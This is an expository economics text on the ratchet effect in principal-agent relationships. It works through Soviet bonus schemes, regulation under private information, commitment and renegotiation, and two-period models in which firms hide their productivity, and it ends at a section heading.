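# The Ratchet Effect: How Agents Respond When a Principal Cannot Promise to Ignore What It Learns

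## What the principal learns and cannot promise to ignore

In economics, the ratchet effect is the distortion that arises when people expect good performance to bring them harder terms later. Suppose a ministry sets a factory a production target, pays its manager a bonus for exceeding it, and raises the target after a good year. A manager who expects this has reason to hold output down in the good year, so the ministry gets less output and learns less about what the factory can do. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, which turns one way and locks against the other. The term also refers to the unrelated tendency of public spending not to fall back after a crisis.

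The idea comes from the study of Soviet planning. Bhaskar (2014) notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that it was already prominent in Berliner's work of 1957. Grigoriadis, in lecture notes on the plan bonuses, describes targets as moving "always up, never down". The planners knew that managers understated what their factories could produce, and tried to design bonuses that took this into account. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) set out the two main schemes in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. The older one paid a sum for meeting the target and a modest rate for each unit above it, and deducted a higher rate for each unit below. The newer one let the manager choose the target within limits, then applied the same kind of reward around the chosen figure. If the newer scheme runs for a single year, the manager does best to announce the true figure. Over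 several years, the planner can use the announcement to set later targets, so the manager again has a reason to understate. Keren, Miller and Thornton found in *The Ratchet* that under the orthodox Soviet bonus the ratchet usually, but not always, keeps a bonus-maximising manager from producing at capacity.

The ratchet effect does not depend on central planning. Freixas and colleagues observe that a fast typist soon has more typing to do. When a regulated firm cuts its costs, the regulator may cut the price the firm can charge. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes a factory worker interviewed by Stanley Mathewson for a 1931 book on American workplaces, whose conclusion was "never to work at anything like full capacity". Economists call the party that sets the terms the principal and the party that acts under them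 the agent. Ministries, regulators and employers are principals, and the factories, utilities and workers under them are agents.

### What a moving target does to a bonus

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, gave the problem its first compact treatment, by writing the adjustment of the target into the manager's own calculation. A simple version needs only three numbers. The ministry pays a bonus b for each unit of output above the target. Each year it raises the target by a fraction g of the previous year's excess, and lowers it in the same way after a shortfall. The manager discounts future money at the interest rate r. With y for output and q for the target, the rule is

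q(next year) = q + g·(y − q).

Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and changes nothing afterwards. The bonus rises by b at once. Next year's target is higher by g, which costs the manager b·g. In that year the factory beats its target by less than it otherwise would have, so part of the increase melts away, and the target for the year after is higher by g(1 − g). After k years the remaining increase is g(1 − g)^(k−1). Discounting each of these losses and adding them up gives

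b·g/(1 + r) + b·g(1 − g)/(1 + r)² + b·g(1 − g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = b·g/(r + g).

The extra unit is therefore worth b − b·g/(r + g) to the manager, or

b·r/(r + g).

With g = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is one sixth of b. If the bonus is 6 roubles, the manager gains 6 now and loses 3 next year, 1.50 the year after, then 0.75, and so on. The losses have a present value of 5 roubles, which leaves 1. Without discounting, they would total 6 whatever the value of g, because the increases in later targets always add up to the one unit of extra output. The manager therefore pays back the whole gain and keeps only the interest from having had the money early. The bonus is a weaker incentive for a more patient manager, and as r approaches zero it gives no incentive at all.

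The result depends on how long past performance affects the target. In the model that Bojilov and colleagues use, a good period raises only the next goal, and the same values of g and r would leave the agent about 55 per cent of the bonus. Real formulas can reach further back. Bojilov and colleagues study the sales force of CCU, the largest Chilean producer and distributor of beverages, where analysts compute each seller's monthly goal as 25 per cent of last month's sales, 15 per cent of the month before, 10 per cent of the month before that, and 50 per cent of the same month a year earlier. The weights add up to one, so an extra case of beer sold today adds a total of one case to the goals of the following twelve months. If the commission were a fixed amount for each unit above the goal, a seller who discounts at 10 per cent a year would keep about a twentieth of the commission on that case.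 The actual commission follows a curve with a floor and a cap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

This looks severe, but the ministry can offset it because the rule is known. If it wants the manager to respond as if to a bonus of 6, it can offer 36, since one sixth of 36 is 6. The manager doesn't have to guess either, because Weitzman's enterprise faces a known feedback formula and does the best it can under it.

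Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of CCU's sales units set goals at their own discretion instead of by formula. A seller in such a unit has to consider what the supervisor will conclude from a good month, and the supervisor has to consider whether a poor month reflects a poor district or a seller who is holding back. Freixas and colleagues argued that such discretion is usual, because planners mostly look at the results and then do what seems best, without binding themselves to a way of revising their schemes. The ratchet then results from the principal's decisions rather than from a number somebody chose, so a study of it has to explain both what the principal learns and what it wants to do with that knowledge.

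### Types, rents and beliefs

One small example can illustrate all the tools we need from contract theory and game theory. It follows the set-up in Laffont and Tirole's *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A regulator needs a firm to carry out a project each year. It reimburses the firm's cost and pays a fee on top. Without any special effort, a strong firm would spend 20 million on the project and a weak firm 22 million. Being strong or weak is the firm's type, a lasting fact about the agent that affects what the principal wants to do and that only the firm knows at the outset.

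The manager can lower the cost by working harder. Saving e million takes effort that is as unpleasant to the manager as losing e²/8 million. The regulator sees the final cost but not the effort, so a cost of 18 million may come from a weak firm that has saved 4 million or a strong firm that has saved 2 million.

Saving the fourth million costs the manager about a million at the margin, so an effort of 4 is efficient for either type. If the regulator knew the type, it would ask a weak firm for a cost of 18 and a strong firm for 16, and pay each a fee of 2, which exactly covers the effort. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting as by walking away, so the fee here must be at least 2.

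Now suppose the regulator does not know the firm's type. A strong firm can then pass for a weak one. It delivers at 18 with an effort of 2, which costs it 0.5, collects the fee of 2 and keeps 1.5. To get it to deliver at 16, the regulator must leave it at least 1.5, which requires a fee of 3.5. This is an incentive constraint, meaning that each type must prefer the terms meant for it to the terms meant for another. The surplus of 1.5 is the firm's information rent, which it earns only because the regulator does not know its type. The weak firm has no reason to pass for a strong one, because delivering at 16 would require an effort of 6, which would cost it 4.5, more than the fee of 3.5.

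The regulator can reduce the rent by asking less of the weak firm. If it accepts a cost of 19 from weak firms and pays them a fee of 1.125, a strong firm gains only 1.0 by posing as weak, so the fee for a cost of 16 can fall to 3.0. However, the project then costs slightly more than it should whenever the firm really is weak. Laffont and Tirole describe the same trade-off between efficient production and lower rents.

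The regulator's inference from a year's cost depends on how it thinks each type of firm behaves. Suppose that half of all firms are strong and that half of the strong ones pose as weak. Of every four firms, two are weak and deliver at 19, one is strong but also delivers at 19, and one is strong and delivers at 16. If the regulator sees 16, it knows the firm is strong. If it sees 19, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the firm is strong from one in two to one in three. Bayes' rule is the general formula for such updating, and the updated belief is called the posterior.

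The standard way to predict behavior over the whole relationship is to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each party does what is best for it at every stage, given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. A two-year relationship can't be solved by working backwards from the second year alone, because the terms the regulator offers then depend on its beliefs, which depend on how it expects firms to have behaved in the first year. The two years must be solved together. Freixas and colleagues attribute the earlier neglect of the problem to a lack of concepts for such games, which game theorists had only just supplied.

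Suppose the regulator announces that it will pay a strong firm 3.0 again next year. Once the regulator has seen a cost of 16, it knows that 2 is enough to keep the firm at work, and it would rather pay 2. Because the equilibrium is perfect, the firm cannot believe the announcement.

### Three degrees of commitment

How badly the relationship suffers depends on what the principal can commit to. Under full commitment, it can bind itself at the start to a rule for how all later terms will depend on what it learns. The regulator still sees the cost of 16 and draws the right conclusion, but it can act on that conclusion only in ways the original contract provides for. Being able to commit can never hurt the principal, since, as Freixas and colleagues point out, it could always commit to whatever it would have done anyway.

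A long-term contract open to renegotiation is weaker. Neither party can change it alone, so the regulator cannot simply cut the fee, but the two may replace it whenever both prefer something else. In the example, this does harm. Suppose the contract promises the terms above for two years, and a firm delivers at 19 in the first. The regulator infers that the firm is weak. The lenient target was meant to discourage strong firms from posing as weak, and now that the first year is over, it only wastes money. Moving the firm to a cost of 18 saves 1 million and requires 0.875 million more in fees, which leaves 0.125 million to share, so both sides will sign. A strong firm that foresees this has more to gain by posing as weak, because the second-year terms for weak firms will be better than the contract says.

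The arrangement with the least commitment is a series of short-term contracts. Each contract binds for one period. The principal then offers whatever terms are best for it at that point, and the agent can accept or leave. Laffont and Tirole study this kind of relationship.

The table gives the strong firm's surplus in the example, in millions and without discounting. In each case, the regulator offers the same first-year terms and takes a cost of 19 as proof that the firm is weak.

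| Commitment | Reveals its type: year 1 + year 2 | Poses as weak: year 1 + year 2 | Gain from posing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 1.0 + 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 | 0 |
| Long-term contract, renegotiated | 1.0 + 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Short-term contracts | 1.0 + 0 | 1.0 + 1.5 | 1.5 |

These figures measure temptation but do not yet describe an equilibrium, because a regulator that understands the temptation will stop taking 19 at face value and may also change the first-year terms.

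### Why the promise is missing

If commitment is never a disadvantage, we need to explain why principals so often do without it. Freixas and colleagues admit that planners may not have noticed the benefit, but they think there are deeper reasons. The promise may not be credible, because whoever is free to design a scheme is usually free to redesign it. Planners leave office, and a successor may feel no duty to honour the old scheme. Plans that cover many years and many factories take considerable resources to draw up. A planner also keeps learning from sources other than output. It may get inside information about effort, or the value of the product may change. A complete contract would have to state in advance what follows from every such piece of news, which makes commitment harder to write into a contract but, they add, not undesirable in itself.

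Laffont and Tirole give two of the same reasons: an administration cannot bind the next one, and contracts leave some decisions open because nobody can foresee everything. They add that the second is hard to escape when an agent who handles today's work well will probably also be good at tasks nobody can yet describe, such as running next year's machines. No contract can set the terms for those tasks now, but today's results will affect the terms set later. They also note that a principal who expects to be replaced cares less about the future than the firm does. It gets little benefit from what its successor would learn, so it has even less reason to pay the firm for showing its strength.

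The obstacles are more serious in some settings than in others. CCU did replace its supervisors' discretion with the goal formula and wrote the new system into its labour contracts, and according to Bojilov and colleagues, its sellers believed the change was permanent. Selling beverages is a repetitive job with a countable result, which must help. But the company committed only to a rule for using past sales. Bojilov and colleagues consider the stronger promise, never to use them at all, unrealistic. Renegotiation is a separate difficulty, because a court that holds each party to a contract will not normally stop both of them from agreeing on a new one. Bhaskar therefore treats the promise not to renegotiate as one that a principal must be able to make in addition to the contract itself.

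### Hiding strength and hiding weakness

So far the agent has wanted to look worse than it is, because the regulator uses good news to tighten the terms. If a principal instead uses bad news to end the relationship, the agent wants to look better than it is. Suppose the regulator intends to replace any firm it finds to be weak. A weak firm can still deliver at 16 with an effort of 6, which costs it 4.5 against a fee of 3.0. It loses 1.5 this year, and it will accept the loss if keeping the contract is worth more than that to it later.

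A good record can also help the agent. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) examines managers whose later wages rise with the ability that their past results suggest, which gives them a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Laffont and Tirole note that Holmstrom's agent tries to prove that he is efficient, while theirs may try to prove the contrary. They trace the difference to the models' assumptions. Holmstrom's agent does not know his own ability at the start, his pay cannot depend directly on his output, and other employers compete for him, so a good record raises what he can earn. Laffont and Tirole's firm knows its type and has the same outside opportunities whatever its record, so only the regulator acts on that record.

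Both distortions are inefficient. The strong firm that delivers at 19 makes too little effort, since saving another million would cost its manager less than 0.4. The weak firm that delivers at 16 makes too much, since the last million it saves costs its manager almost 1.4.

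## The benchmark of full commitment

A principal that cannot commit to ignoring what it learns loses the difference between its payoff with that commitment and its payoff without it. The payoff with commitment is easier to find because it is based on a single-period relationship, where no one can use information later and so no promise is needed.

### One period and two types

Freixas and colleagues study a planner who buys output from a firm that alone knows whether it is weak or strong. The planner pays a fixed sum a plus a bonus b for each unit of output. If a is negative, the scheme works like a quota, with the bonus starting only above a certain output. Each unit of money paid to the firm costs society an extra λ, because the taxes that raise it distort the economy. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, cite suggested values for λ of about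 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones.

In a constructed example, producing y units costs the firm y²/(2θ), where θ is 1 for a weak firm and 2 for a strong one, and the two types are equally likely. A unit of output is worth 2 to society, and λ is 1, so each unit of money paid costs society 1 + λ = 2. A unit of output therefore justifies a payment of at most 1. This is the net value of output, s, which in general equals the social value divided by 1 + λ.

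A firm increases output until its marginal cost equals the bonus b, so a weak firm produces b and a strong one produces 2b. Before the fixed sum, the weak firm earns a profit of b²/2 and the strong one b². If the planner knew the firm's type, it would set the bonus at 1, so that the firm weighs output as society does, and choose the fixed sum that leaves the firm with zero profit. Welfare is the value of the output minus the production cost and λ times the payment. This is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 with a weak firm and 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 with a strong one, or 1.5 on average.

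A planner who does not know the type has to offer both firms the same scheme. The weak firm refuses any fixed sum below −b²/2. The strong firm gets that sum too, and keeps b² − b²/2 = b²/2 as its information rent, which the planner cannot take away without driving out the weak firm. Excluding weak firms here would lower average welfare to 1. It would raise welfare only if fewer than about 29 per cent of firms were weak.

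Welfare is now 2b − b² with a weak firm and 4b − 2.5b² with a strong one. The average, 3b − 1.75b², is highest at b = 3/3.5 = 6/7.

| What the planner knows | Bonus | Output, weak and strong | Strong firm's rent | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The type | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only the odds, bonus equal to s | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Only the odds, best bonus | 6/7 | 0.857 and 1.714 | 0.367 | 1.286 |

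The best bonus is below the net value of output because a higher bonus raises the strong firm's rent. At a bonus of 1, the last unit produced is worth just what it costs, so a small cut in the bonus barely reduces the surplus from production but does reduce the rent. Cutting the bonus from 1 to 6/7 lowers the surplus by 0.031 and the expected rent by 0.066. A bonus above 1 would increase the rent and lead firms to produce output that is not worth its cost.

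The rent also depends on how likely the planner thinks it is that the firm is weak. If two firms in three were weak, the best bonus would be 8/9 and the rent 0.395. If the planner were certain that the firm was weak, it would set the bonus at 1, and a strong firm would earn 0.5. Freixas and colleagues call this the basic reason a firm would like to seem less productive than it is.

The planner can do better than linear pay by offering two packages, each a fixed output for a fixed payment. In the example, the best pair is an output of 0.8 for a payment of 0.32 and an output of 2 for 1.16. The weak firm takes the smaller package and breaks even. The strong firm would earn 0.16 from either, so it is willing to take the larger. Average welfare rises to 1.40 because posing as weak is less attractive. A strong firm that takes the weak firm's package must stop at 0.8, while under linear pay it can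 go on producing and collecting the bonus. As under linear pay, the strong firm earns a rent and the weak firm produces too little.

### Why the best plan repeats itself

Suppose the relationship now lasts two years. The firm's type stays the same, both sides value the second year at δ times the first, and the planner can commit at the start to any plan. The planner can do no better than offer the one-period contract twice, even though it could learn the firm's type in the first year and use that knowledge in the second.

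Laffont and Tirole prove this by comparing a two-year plan to a one-year lottery. A plan that gives the firm one outcome this year and another next year is worth as much, per unit of discounted time, as a one-year contract that gives the first outcome with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second with probability δ/(1 + δ). Such a lottery is never better than the best contract without one, so a plan that varies over time cannot be better than repeating that contract each year.

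The example allows a direct proof. Suppose a plan has the weak firm produce x₁ and then x₂, and the strong firm z₁ and then z₂. The weak firm must at least break even over the two years. A strong firm can always imitate it in both years and collect the same pay. Its costs would be lower by x₁²/4 in the first year and x₂²/4 in the second, so the plan must leave it a rent of at least x₁²/4 + δx₂²/4. Once we subtract that rent, the plan can yield at most

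G(x₁, z₁) + δ·G(x₂, z₂), where G(x, z) = ½(2x − x²) + ½(2z − z²/2 − x²/4).

But G is the average welfare from a one-year contract with outputs x and z, and it is never more than 1.40, so no two-year plan can yield more than 1.40(1 + δ). Offering the packages of 0.8 and 2 in both years yields this maximum.

The proof works because a lasting advantage earns the strong firm a rent in each year that the weak firm produces. Lowering the weak firm's output in either year reduces the rent that the planner must promise at the outset. The planner therefore wants the second-year distortion when it draws up the plan, even though it will know the firm's type by the time the distortion occurs. In Laffont and Tirole's words, the regulator should "commit not to use the information revealed by the firm".

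The same reasoning applies to linear pay if the planner fixes each year's scheme in advance and uses it for every firm. Welfare in each year is then 3b − 1.75b², where b is that year's bonus, so the best bonus is 6/7 in both years. Without discounting, welfare over the two years is 2.571 and the strong firm's rent is 0.735.

### Why commitment cannot hurt

A planner never loses by being able to commit. In any equilibrium without commitment, the planner offers a scheme in the first year, and its strategy specifies which scheme it will offer in the second year for each output it might see. A planner with full commitment can write the same first-year scheme and the same second-year schemes into one contract on the first day.

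The firm then faces the same pay for every possible sequence of outputs as before, so its best choice is unchanged, and so is welfare. (If the firm was indifferent between two outputs, assume it chooses as before.) The committed planner therefore does at least as well as the uncommitted one, and does better if some other list of replies would improve on this one. The argument does not work in reverse, because a planner without commitment can use only replies that it will still want to give when the time comes.

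### What the planner wants to do after a year

Repetition fails that test. Under the linear scheme with a bonus of 6/7, for example, first-year output is either 0.857 or 1.714, so the planner knows the type for certain by the end of the year. The plan still requires the planner to offer the same scheme again.

If the firm is weak, raising the bonus to 1 and adjusting the fixed sum so that the firm still breaks even increases second-year welfare from 0.980 to 1. The firm would agree to this in return for a small share of the gain. If the firm is strong, the planner would like to raise the bonus to 1 and take the whole rent, which would increase welfare from 1.592 to 2. The firm would not consent, because it would lose 0.367.

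Armstrong and Sappington describe the same two temptations for a regulator who sets prices. The regulator would like to cut a high-cost firm's price to its cost and take away a low-cost firm's rent.

In the example, the planner would gain an average of 0.214 in the second year by breaking the plan, which is the entire gap between the one-period optimum of 1.286 and the full-information figure of 1.5. The planner can make this gain only if the firm did not expect it to break the plan.

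### When the type changes

The argument for repetition assumes that the type stays the same. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, analyse a regulator who can commit for the whole relationship while the firm's costs change in ways that only the firm observes. Laffont and Tirole summarise the result for the extreme case, where the type is drawn afresh each period. The committed principal gets the full-information outcome from the second period on, and all the inefficiency falls in the first. This is because the firm, when the two sides sign, knows no more about its later types than the principal does.

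In the example, suppose that the firm draws a new type before the second year, again with equal chances, and ignore discounting. The planner promises a second-year bonus of 1 and a fixed sum of −0.5. A firm that turns out weak will break even and one that turns out strong will earn 0.5, so at signing every firm expects a second-year rent of 0.25. Both sides can calculate this rent, and the planner deducts it from the first year's pay. The firm still accepts, since it expects to get the money back, and the second year yields the full 1.5 on average.

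Past output is now uninformative about the firm's next type, so there is no ratchet effect. The planner still needs to make a promise, though, because once the second year begins and the firm has learned its new type, the planner would rather cut the bonus to 6/7. Average welfare from then on would be 1.286 instead of 1.25. The firm will want protection against this cut when it signs, but its first-year output doesn't affect how likely the cut is. A principal can therefore be worse off for lacking commitment even when there is no ratchet effect.

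Most real types probably lie somewhere in between. Let a firm keep its type with probability q and switch to the other type otherwise. Being strong this year then raises the chance of being strong next year by m = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If the planner uses one linear scheme a year for all firms, it can collect part of next year's rent in advance, as it did with redrawn types. The strong firm keeps only a fraction m of that rent. Average second-year welfare becomes 3b − 1.5b² − m·b²/4, and the best second-year bonus is

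b = 6/(6 + m).

The planner distorts later production only to the extent that a firm's current type predicts its later type. The bonus is 6/7 when types are constant (m = 1), 12/13, or about 0.92, when three in four firms keep their type, and 1 when types are redrawn (m = 0).

In Baron and Besanko's model, the optimal prices likewise depend on an "informativeness measure", which shows how information from one period will enter later terms. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) covers relationships that last many periods, and its formula for the agent's payoff includes "impulse response functions", which capture the effect of the current type on later ones. In the example, the number m captures this effect.

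### Whether to promise to ignore everything

Research on Soviet bonuses suggests that a principal with full commitment can do better by using what it learns than by promising to disregard it. Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, compared fixed targets with targets that the planner revises by a rule announced in advance. Freixas and colleagues report his finding that revising targets by such a rule is generally better, despite the ratchet effect.

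The two results are compatible because the proof that repetition is optimal assumes the planner can use any contract. If pay must be linear, a rule that reacts to past output can beat repetition even when the type never changes. In the earlier example with a constant type and no discounting, suppose the planner keeps the first-year scheme, with its bonus of 6/7, and commits to a rule for the second year. A firm that produced no more than 0.857 in the first year gets the same scheme again, while a firm that produced more gets a bonus of 1 and a lower fixed sum, −0.816 instead of −0.367.

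This is a ratchet, since the strong firm's second-year rent falls from 0.367 to 0.184 if it reveals its strength. Yet the firm does not gain by hiding. It earns 0.367 and then 0.184 if it produces 1.714 in the first year, and the same total, in reverse order, if it holds output down to 0.857. A slightly higher fixed sum for firms that reveal themselves would make the strong firm prefer to do so. The weak firm would not want the new terms because it would make a loss under them. Welfare over the two years is 2.684, compared with 2.571 under repetition.

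The planner gains because a strong firm loses something in the first year by posing as weak under linear pay, and the rule uses that loss to reduce the firm's rent in the second. The planner must stop reducing the rent at the point where the firm would start to hide, and without commitment it could not promise to stop there. If the planner offers the two packages instead of linear pay, repeating them yields 2.80 over the two years, and no revision rule can do better. Whether a committed principal should ignore what it learns therefore depends on how freely it can write the contract and how long the agent's type lasts. In some other relationships, too, the principal does best by promising to make only partial use of the information.

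A planner can also revise a target without harming the manager. Wang (1993), in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, attributes to Holmstrom the argument that a ratchet can be useful if the planner adjusts the other terms of the bonus along with the target, and sets out a formula by Bennett that does so. Under the newer Soviet scheme, the planner proposed a tentative target with a basic bonus attached, and the manager earned a further amount, β, for each unit by which the target he chose exceeded the tentative one. In Bennett's version, whenever the planner raises the tentative target by 10 units, it also raises the basic bonus by 10β. The manager loses 10β from the higher tentative target but gets it back in the basic bonus, so he earns the same as before for any choice of target and output and has no reason to hold back this year. The planner can keep its figures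 up to date, provided the manager can rely on it to raise the basic bonus each time.

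## Hiding high productivity in a two-period relationship

A planner who cannot commit will use the first year's output against the firm, so a strong firm has to decide whether to reveal its high productivity. Freixas and colleagues model this decision as a two-year game. Each year, the planner offers a short-term contract with a fixed sum and a bonus, and the firm then chooses its output. The firm's type stays the same in both years, and δ is again the discount factor.

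We use the earlier example again, in which the two types are equally likely, the net value of output is 1 and the best one-year bonus is 6/7. A firm that looks only at the current year produces b if it is weak and 2b if it is strong. For now the planner wants both types to operate, so the first-year fixed sum is again −b²/2.

### What a strong firm gives up by hiding

A weak firm earns no profit in the second year, whatever the planner believes. If the planner thinks the firm may be weak, it sets the fixed sum so that a weak firm just breaks even. If it is sure the firm is strong, it offers terms that a weak firm would refuse. A weak firm therefore gains nothing by influencing the planner's beliefs, so it produces b, its best output for the first year alone.

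A strong firm should produce either b, to hide its strength, or 2b. If it produces anything other than b, the planner infers that it is strong and takes its whole second-year profit. A firm that reveals itself should therefore choose the output that maximizes its first-year profit, which is 2b. Bayes' rule does not determine what the planner should believe after an output that neither type would choose, so Freixas and colleagues make the simplest assumption that works, which is that the planner attributes any such output to a strong firm.

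Hiding has a price. At an output of 2b, the strong firm collects 2b² in bonus and bears a cost of b², which leaves b². At an output of b, it collects b² and bears a cost of b²/4, which leaves 3b²/4. The difference is the concealment cost:

concealment cost = b²/4.

The fixed sum doesn't affect the cost of concealment, because the firm receives it whether or not it hides its productivity. That cost is 0.184 at a bonus of 6/7 and 0.36 at a bonus of 1.2. It grows with the bonus b because the strong firm forgoes b units of output, and a higher bonus also raises what each unit would have earned.

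### Why it pays to look weak

Let ν be the probability that the planner assigns to the firm being weak when the second year begins. The best second-year bonus is then

b₂ = (4 − 2ν)/(5 − 3ν),

and a strong firm facing it earns a rent of R(ν) = b₂²/2. As before, this is 0.367 at even odds and 0.5 if the planner is certain that the firm is weak.

The rent rises with ν because the planner keeps the bonus below 1 only to limit that rent. When ν is higher, the planner expects to pay the rent less often, so it gains less from limiting it. It therefore sets a higher bonus, which gives a strong firm a larger rent.

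Freixas and colleagues prove for general cost functions that the best bonus rises with the share of weak firms. If that share goes up, the new population is equivalent to a group with the old proportions plus an extra group of weak firms. The old bonus was best for the first group, and the best bonus for the extra weak firms is the net value of output, which is higher. The best bonus for the whole population must therefore be higher than the old one.

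### Pooling, separating and the case between

The strong firm compares the concealment cost today with the rent it would earn tomorrow by hiding its productivity, discounted by δ. That rent depends on how many other strong firms the planner expects to be hiding.

If every strong firm hides, the planner learns nothing from an output of b, so ν stays at one half and hiding earns δ·R(½), or 0.367δ. Pooling is an equilibrium if the concealment cost is at most this amount. If no strong firm hides, the planner takes an output of b as proof of weakness, and a single strong firm that hid would earn δ·R(1), or 0.5δ. Separation is an equilibrium if the concealment cost is at least 0.5δ.

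| Outcome in the first year | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling: every strong firm hides | b²/4 ≤ δ·R(½) | b ≤ (6/7)·√(2δ) |
| Semi-separating: some strong firms hide | δ·R(½) < b²/4 < δ·R(1) | b between the two limits |
| Separating: no strong firm hides | b²/4 ≥ δ·R(1) | b ≥ √(2δ) |

In the middle range the strong firm randomises. Take δ = 0.9 and a first-year bonus of 1.2, so that hiding costs 0.36. Hiding would earn 0.33 if every strong firm hid, so some would prefer to reveal themselves, and 0.45 if none did, so some would start hiding. The gain from hiding equals its cost when 55 per cent of strong firms reveal themselves. Of every hundred firms, 50 weak ones and about 22 strong ones then produce 1.2, so the posterior probability that such a firm is weak is 0.69. The planner then sets a second-year bonus of 0.894, which gives a hidden strong firm a rent of 0.40, worth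 0.36 today.

The percentage can describe either the probability with which a single firm randomises or the behaviour of a large population of firms. The first reading is a little odd, because an indifferent firm has no reason to prefer that probability to any other, but only that probability makes the planner's response consistent with the firm's indifference. Freixas and colleagues show that each first-year bonus leads to exactly one of the three outcomes, so the planner knows what to expect from any scheme it announces.

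At the best one-year bonus of 6/7, the types separate if δ is below about 0.367 and pool if it is above 0.5. A planner who keeps the one-year scheme will therefore learn nothing from the first year if the second year counts for more than half as much as the first. For δ = 0.9, the types pool at bonuses up to about 1.15 and separate fully only from about 1.34.

These limits rise as the types become more alike. With quadratic costs, full separation requires a bonus of at least √(δθ₂/(θ₂ − θ₁)) times the net value of output, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two productivities. If the strong firm were only 10 per cent more productive than the weak one and δ were 0.9, that factor would be 3.15, so the planner would have to pay about three times the net value of output to learn about a difference that matters little.

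### The best first-year bonus

The planner chooses the first-year bonus knowing how the firm will respond. The table shows the planner's options at δ = 0.9. The last column is the first-year figure plus 0.9 times the second-year figure.

| First-year bonus | Strong firms that reveal themselves | Welfare, year 1 | Welfare, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.857, the best for one year | none | 1.071 | 1.286 | 2.229 |
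| 1.143, the best with pooling | none | 1.143 | 1.286 | 2.300 |
| 1.2, about the best overall | 55% | 1.107 | 1.400 | 2.367 |
| 1.342, the lowest that separates | all | 0.875 | 1.500 | 2.225 |
| 0.857 in both years, with commitment | all | 1.286 | 1.286 | 2.443 |

The best first-year bonus is about 1.2, well above the one-year figure of 6/7 and even above the net value of output, which a planner concerned with only one year would never exceed. Freixas and colleagues say the mark of the ratchet effect in their model is that the planner may adopt a scheme that is wrong for the current year in order to get information. The ratchet effect weakens the firm's response, since many strong firms produce 1.2 when an output of 2 would be efficient, and the planner reacts by offering a stronger bonus.

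The principal has two reasons to raise the bonus. A higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, so fewer strong firms hide. It also gets more output from those that still hide, which match the weak firm's output at half the marginal cost. When every strong firm hides, the second reason alone justifies raising the bonus from 0.857 to 1.143.

From there on, the planner gives up first-year welfare for information. Raising the bonus from 1.143 to 1.2 lowers first-year welfare by 0.036 and raises second-year welfare by 0.114. At a bonus of 1.2, a strong firm yields first-year welfare of 1.20 if it reveals itself and 1.32 if it hides, because the revealing firm produces 2.4 units, more than is efficient, and the planner pays the full bonus on each. Freixas and colleagues remark that this first-year advantage of pooling makes their results harder to prove than one would expect.

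They find that the first-year bonus is never below its one-year level as long as the concealment cost rises with the bonus, which it always does when costs are quadratic. For other cost functions, whether it rises depends on how the curvature of the cost changes with output, and they acknowledge that little is known about this. If a higher bonus lowered the concealment cost, the case for raising the bonus could fail.

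How far the planner raises the bonus depends on the discount factor δ. If the one-year bonus already separates the types, it remains the best choice, so a planner with δ below 0.367 keeps it. If a bonus equal to the net value of output would separate them, the planner never sets a higher one. In the example, this is the case for every δ up to 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the best bonus is exactly 1 and every strong firm reveals itself. The bonus rises above 1 only when δ exceeds 0.5.

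Without commitment, the planner can get at most 2.367, about 3 per cent less than the 2.443 it would get by committing to repeat the one-year scheme. If it could instead commit to a revision rule of the kind described earlier, it would get about 2.55.

The strong firm is no worse off when the planner cannot commit. Over the two years it earns 0.72 with a first-year bonus of 1.2, against 0.70 when the planner commits to repeating the one-year scheme. If the planner left the first-year bonus at 6/7, the firm would hide its high productivity and earn only 0.51.

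### Shutting out the weak firm

So far the planner has kept the weak firm in operation. The planner can also set first-year terms that only a strong firm will accept, which Freixas and colleagues call a strongly selective scheme. Its advantage is that a strong firm can then pass for a weak one only if it produces nothing and gives up its entire first-year profit.

In the example with δ = 0.9, suppose a firm that stays idle in the first year can return in the second. A strong firm that stayed idle would pass for weak and earn a rent of 0.5 next year, worth 0.45 today, so the planner has to offer it 0.45 to produce now. A bonus of 1 and a fixed sum of −0.55 achieve this. A weak firm would lose 0.05 on these terms, so it stays out. Separating the types through the bonus alone would leave the strong firm twice as much, 0.90. But the planner loses a year of the weak firm's output, and total welfare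 is only 2.13, so excluding the weak firm isn't worthwhile here.

With other numbers, the planner does better by excluding the weak firm in the first year. Suppose the productivities are 1 and 1.5, 18 per cent of firms are weak, and δ is still 0.9. In a single year the planner would barely prefer to keep both types, since welfare is 1.231 with the weak firm and 1.230 without it. Over two years, the best scheme that keeps both types leads every strong firm to hide and yields welfare of 2.27, while excluding the weak firm in the first year yields 2.31. Exclusion lowers first-year welfare by 0.113, but knowing the firm's type raises second-year welfare from 1.231 to 1.410.

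Excluding weak firms is worthwhile here because they are rare, so their absence does little harm, and because the types are so close that the planner would otherwise need a bonus of 1.64 to separate them. Exclusion can be worthwhile even if an idle firm cannot return, for instance because its managers have left. The planner then loses the weak firm's output in both years, but a strong firm gains nothing from staying idle and needs no reward for producing. With the second set of numbers, welfare would then be 2.34. Freixas and colleagues conclude that eliminating "lame ducks" may be socially desirable in a lasting relationship even if it would be a mistake in a single year.

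The method would fail if the second year counted for more than the first, because the fixed sum needed to bring in the strong firm at a bonus of 1 would also attract the weak firm. The weak firm could take the first-year profit and refuse the second-year terms. To keep the weak firm out, the planner would have to raise the bonus above √δ and accept too much output from the strong firm.

### How much depends on linear pay

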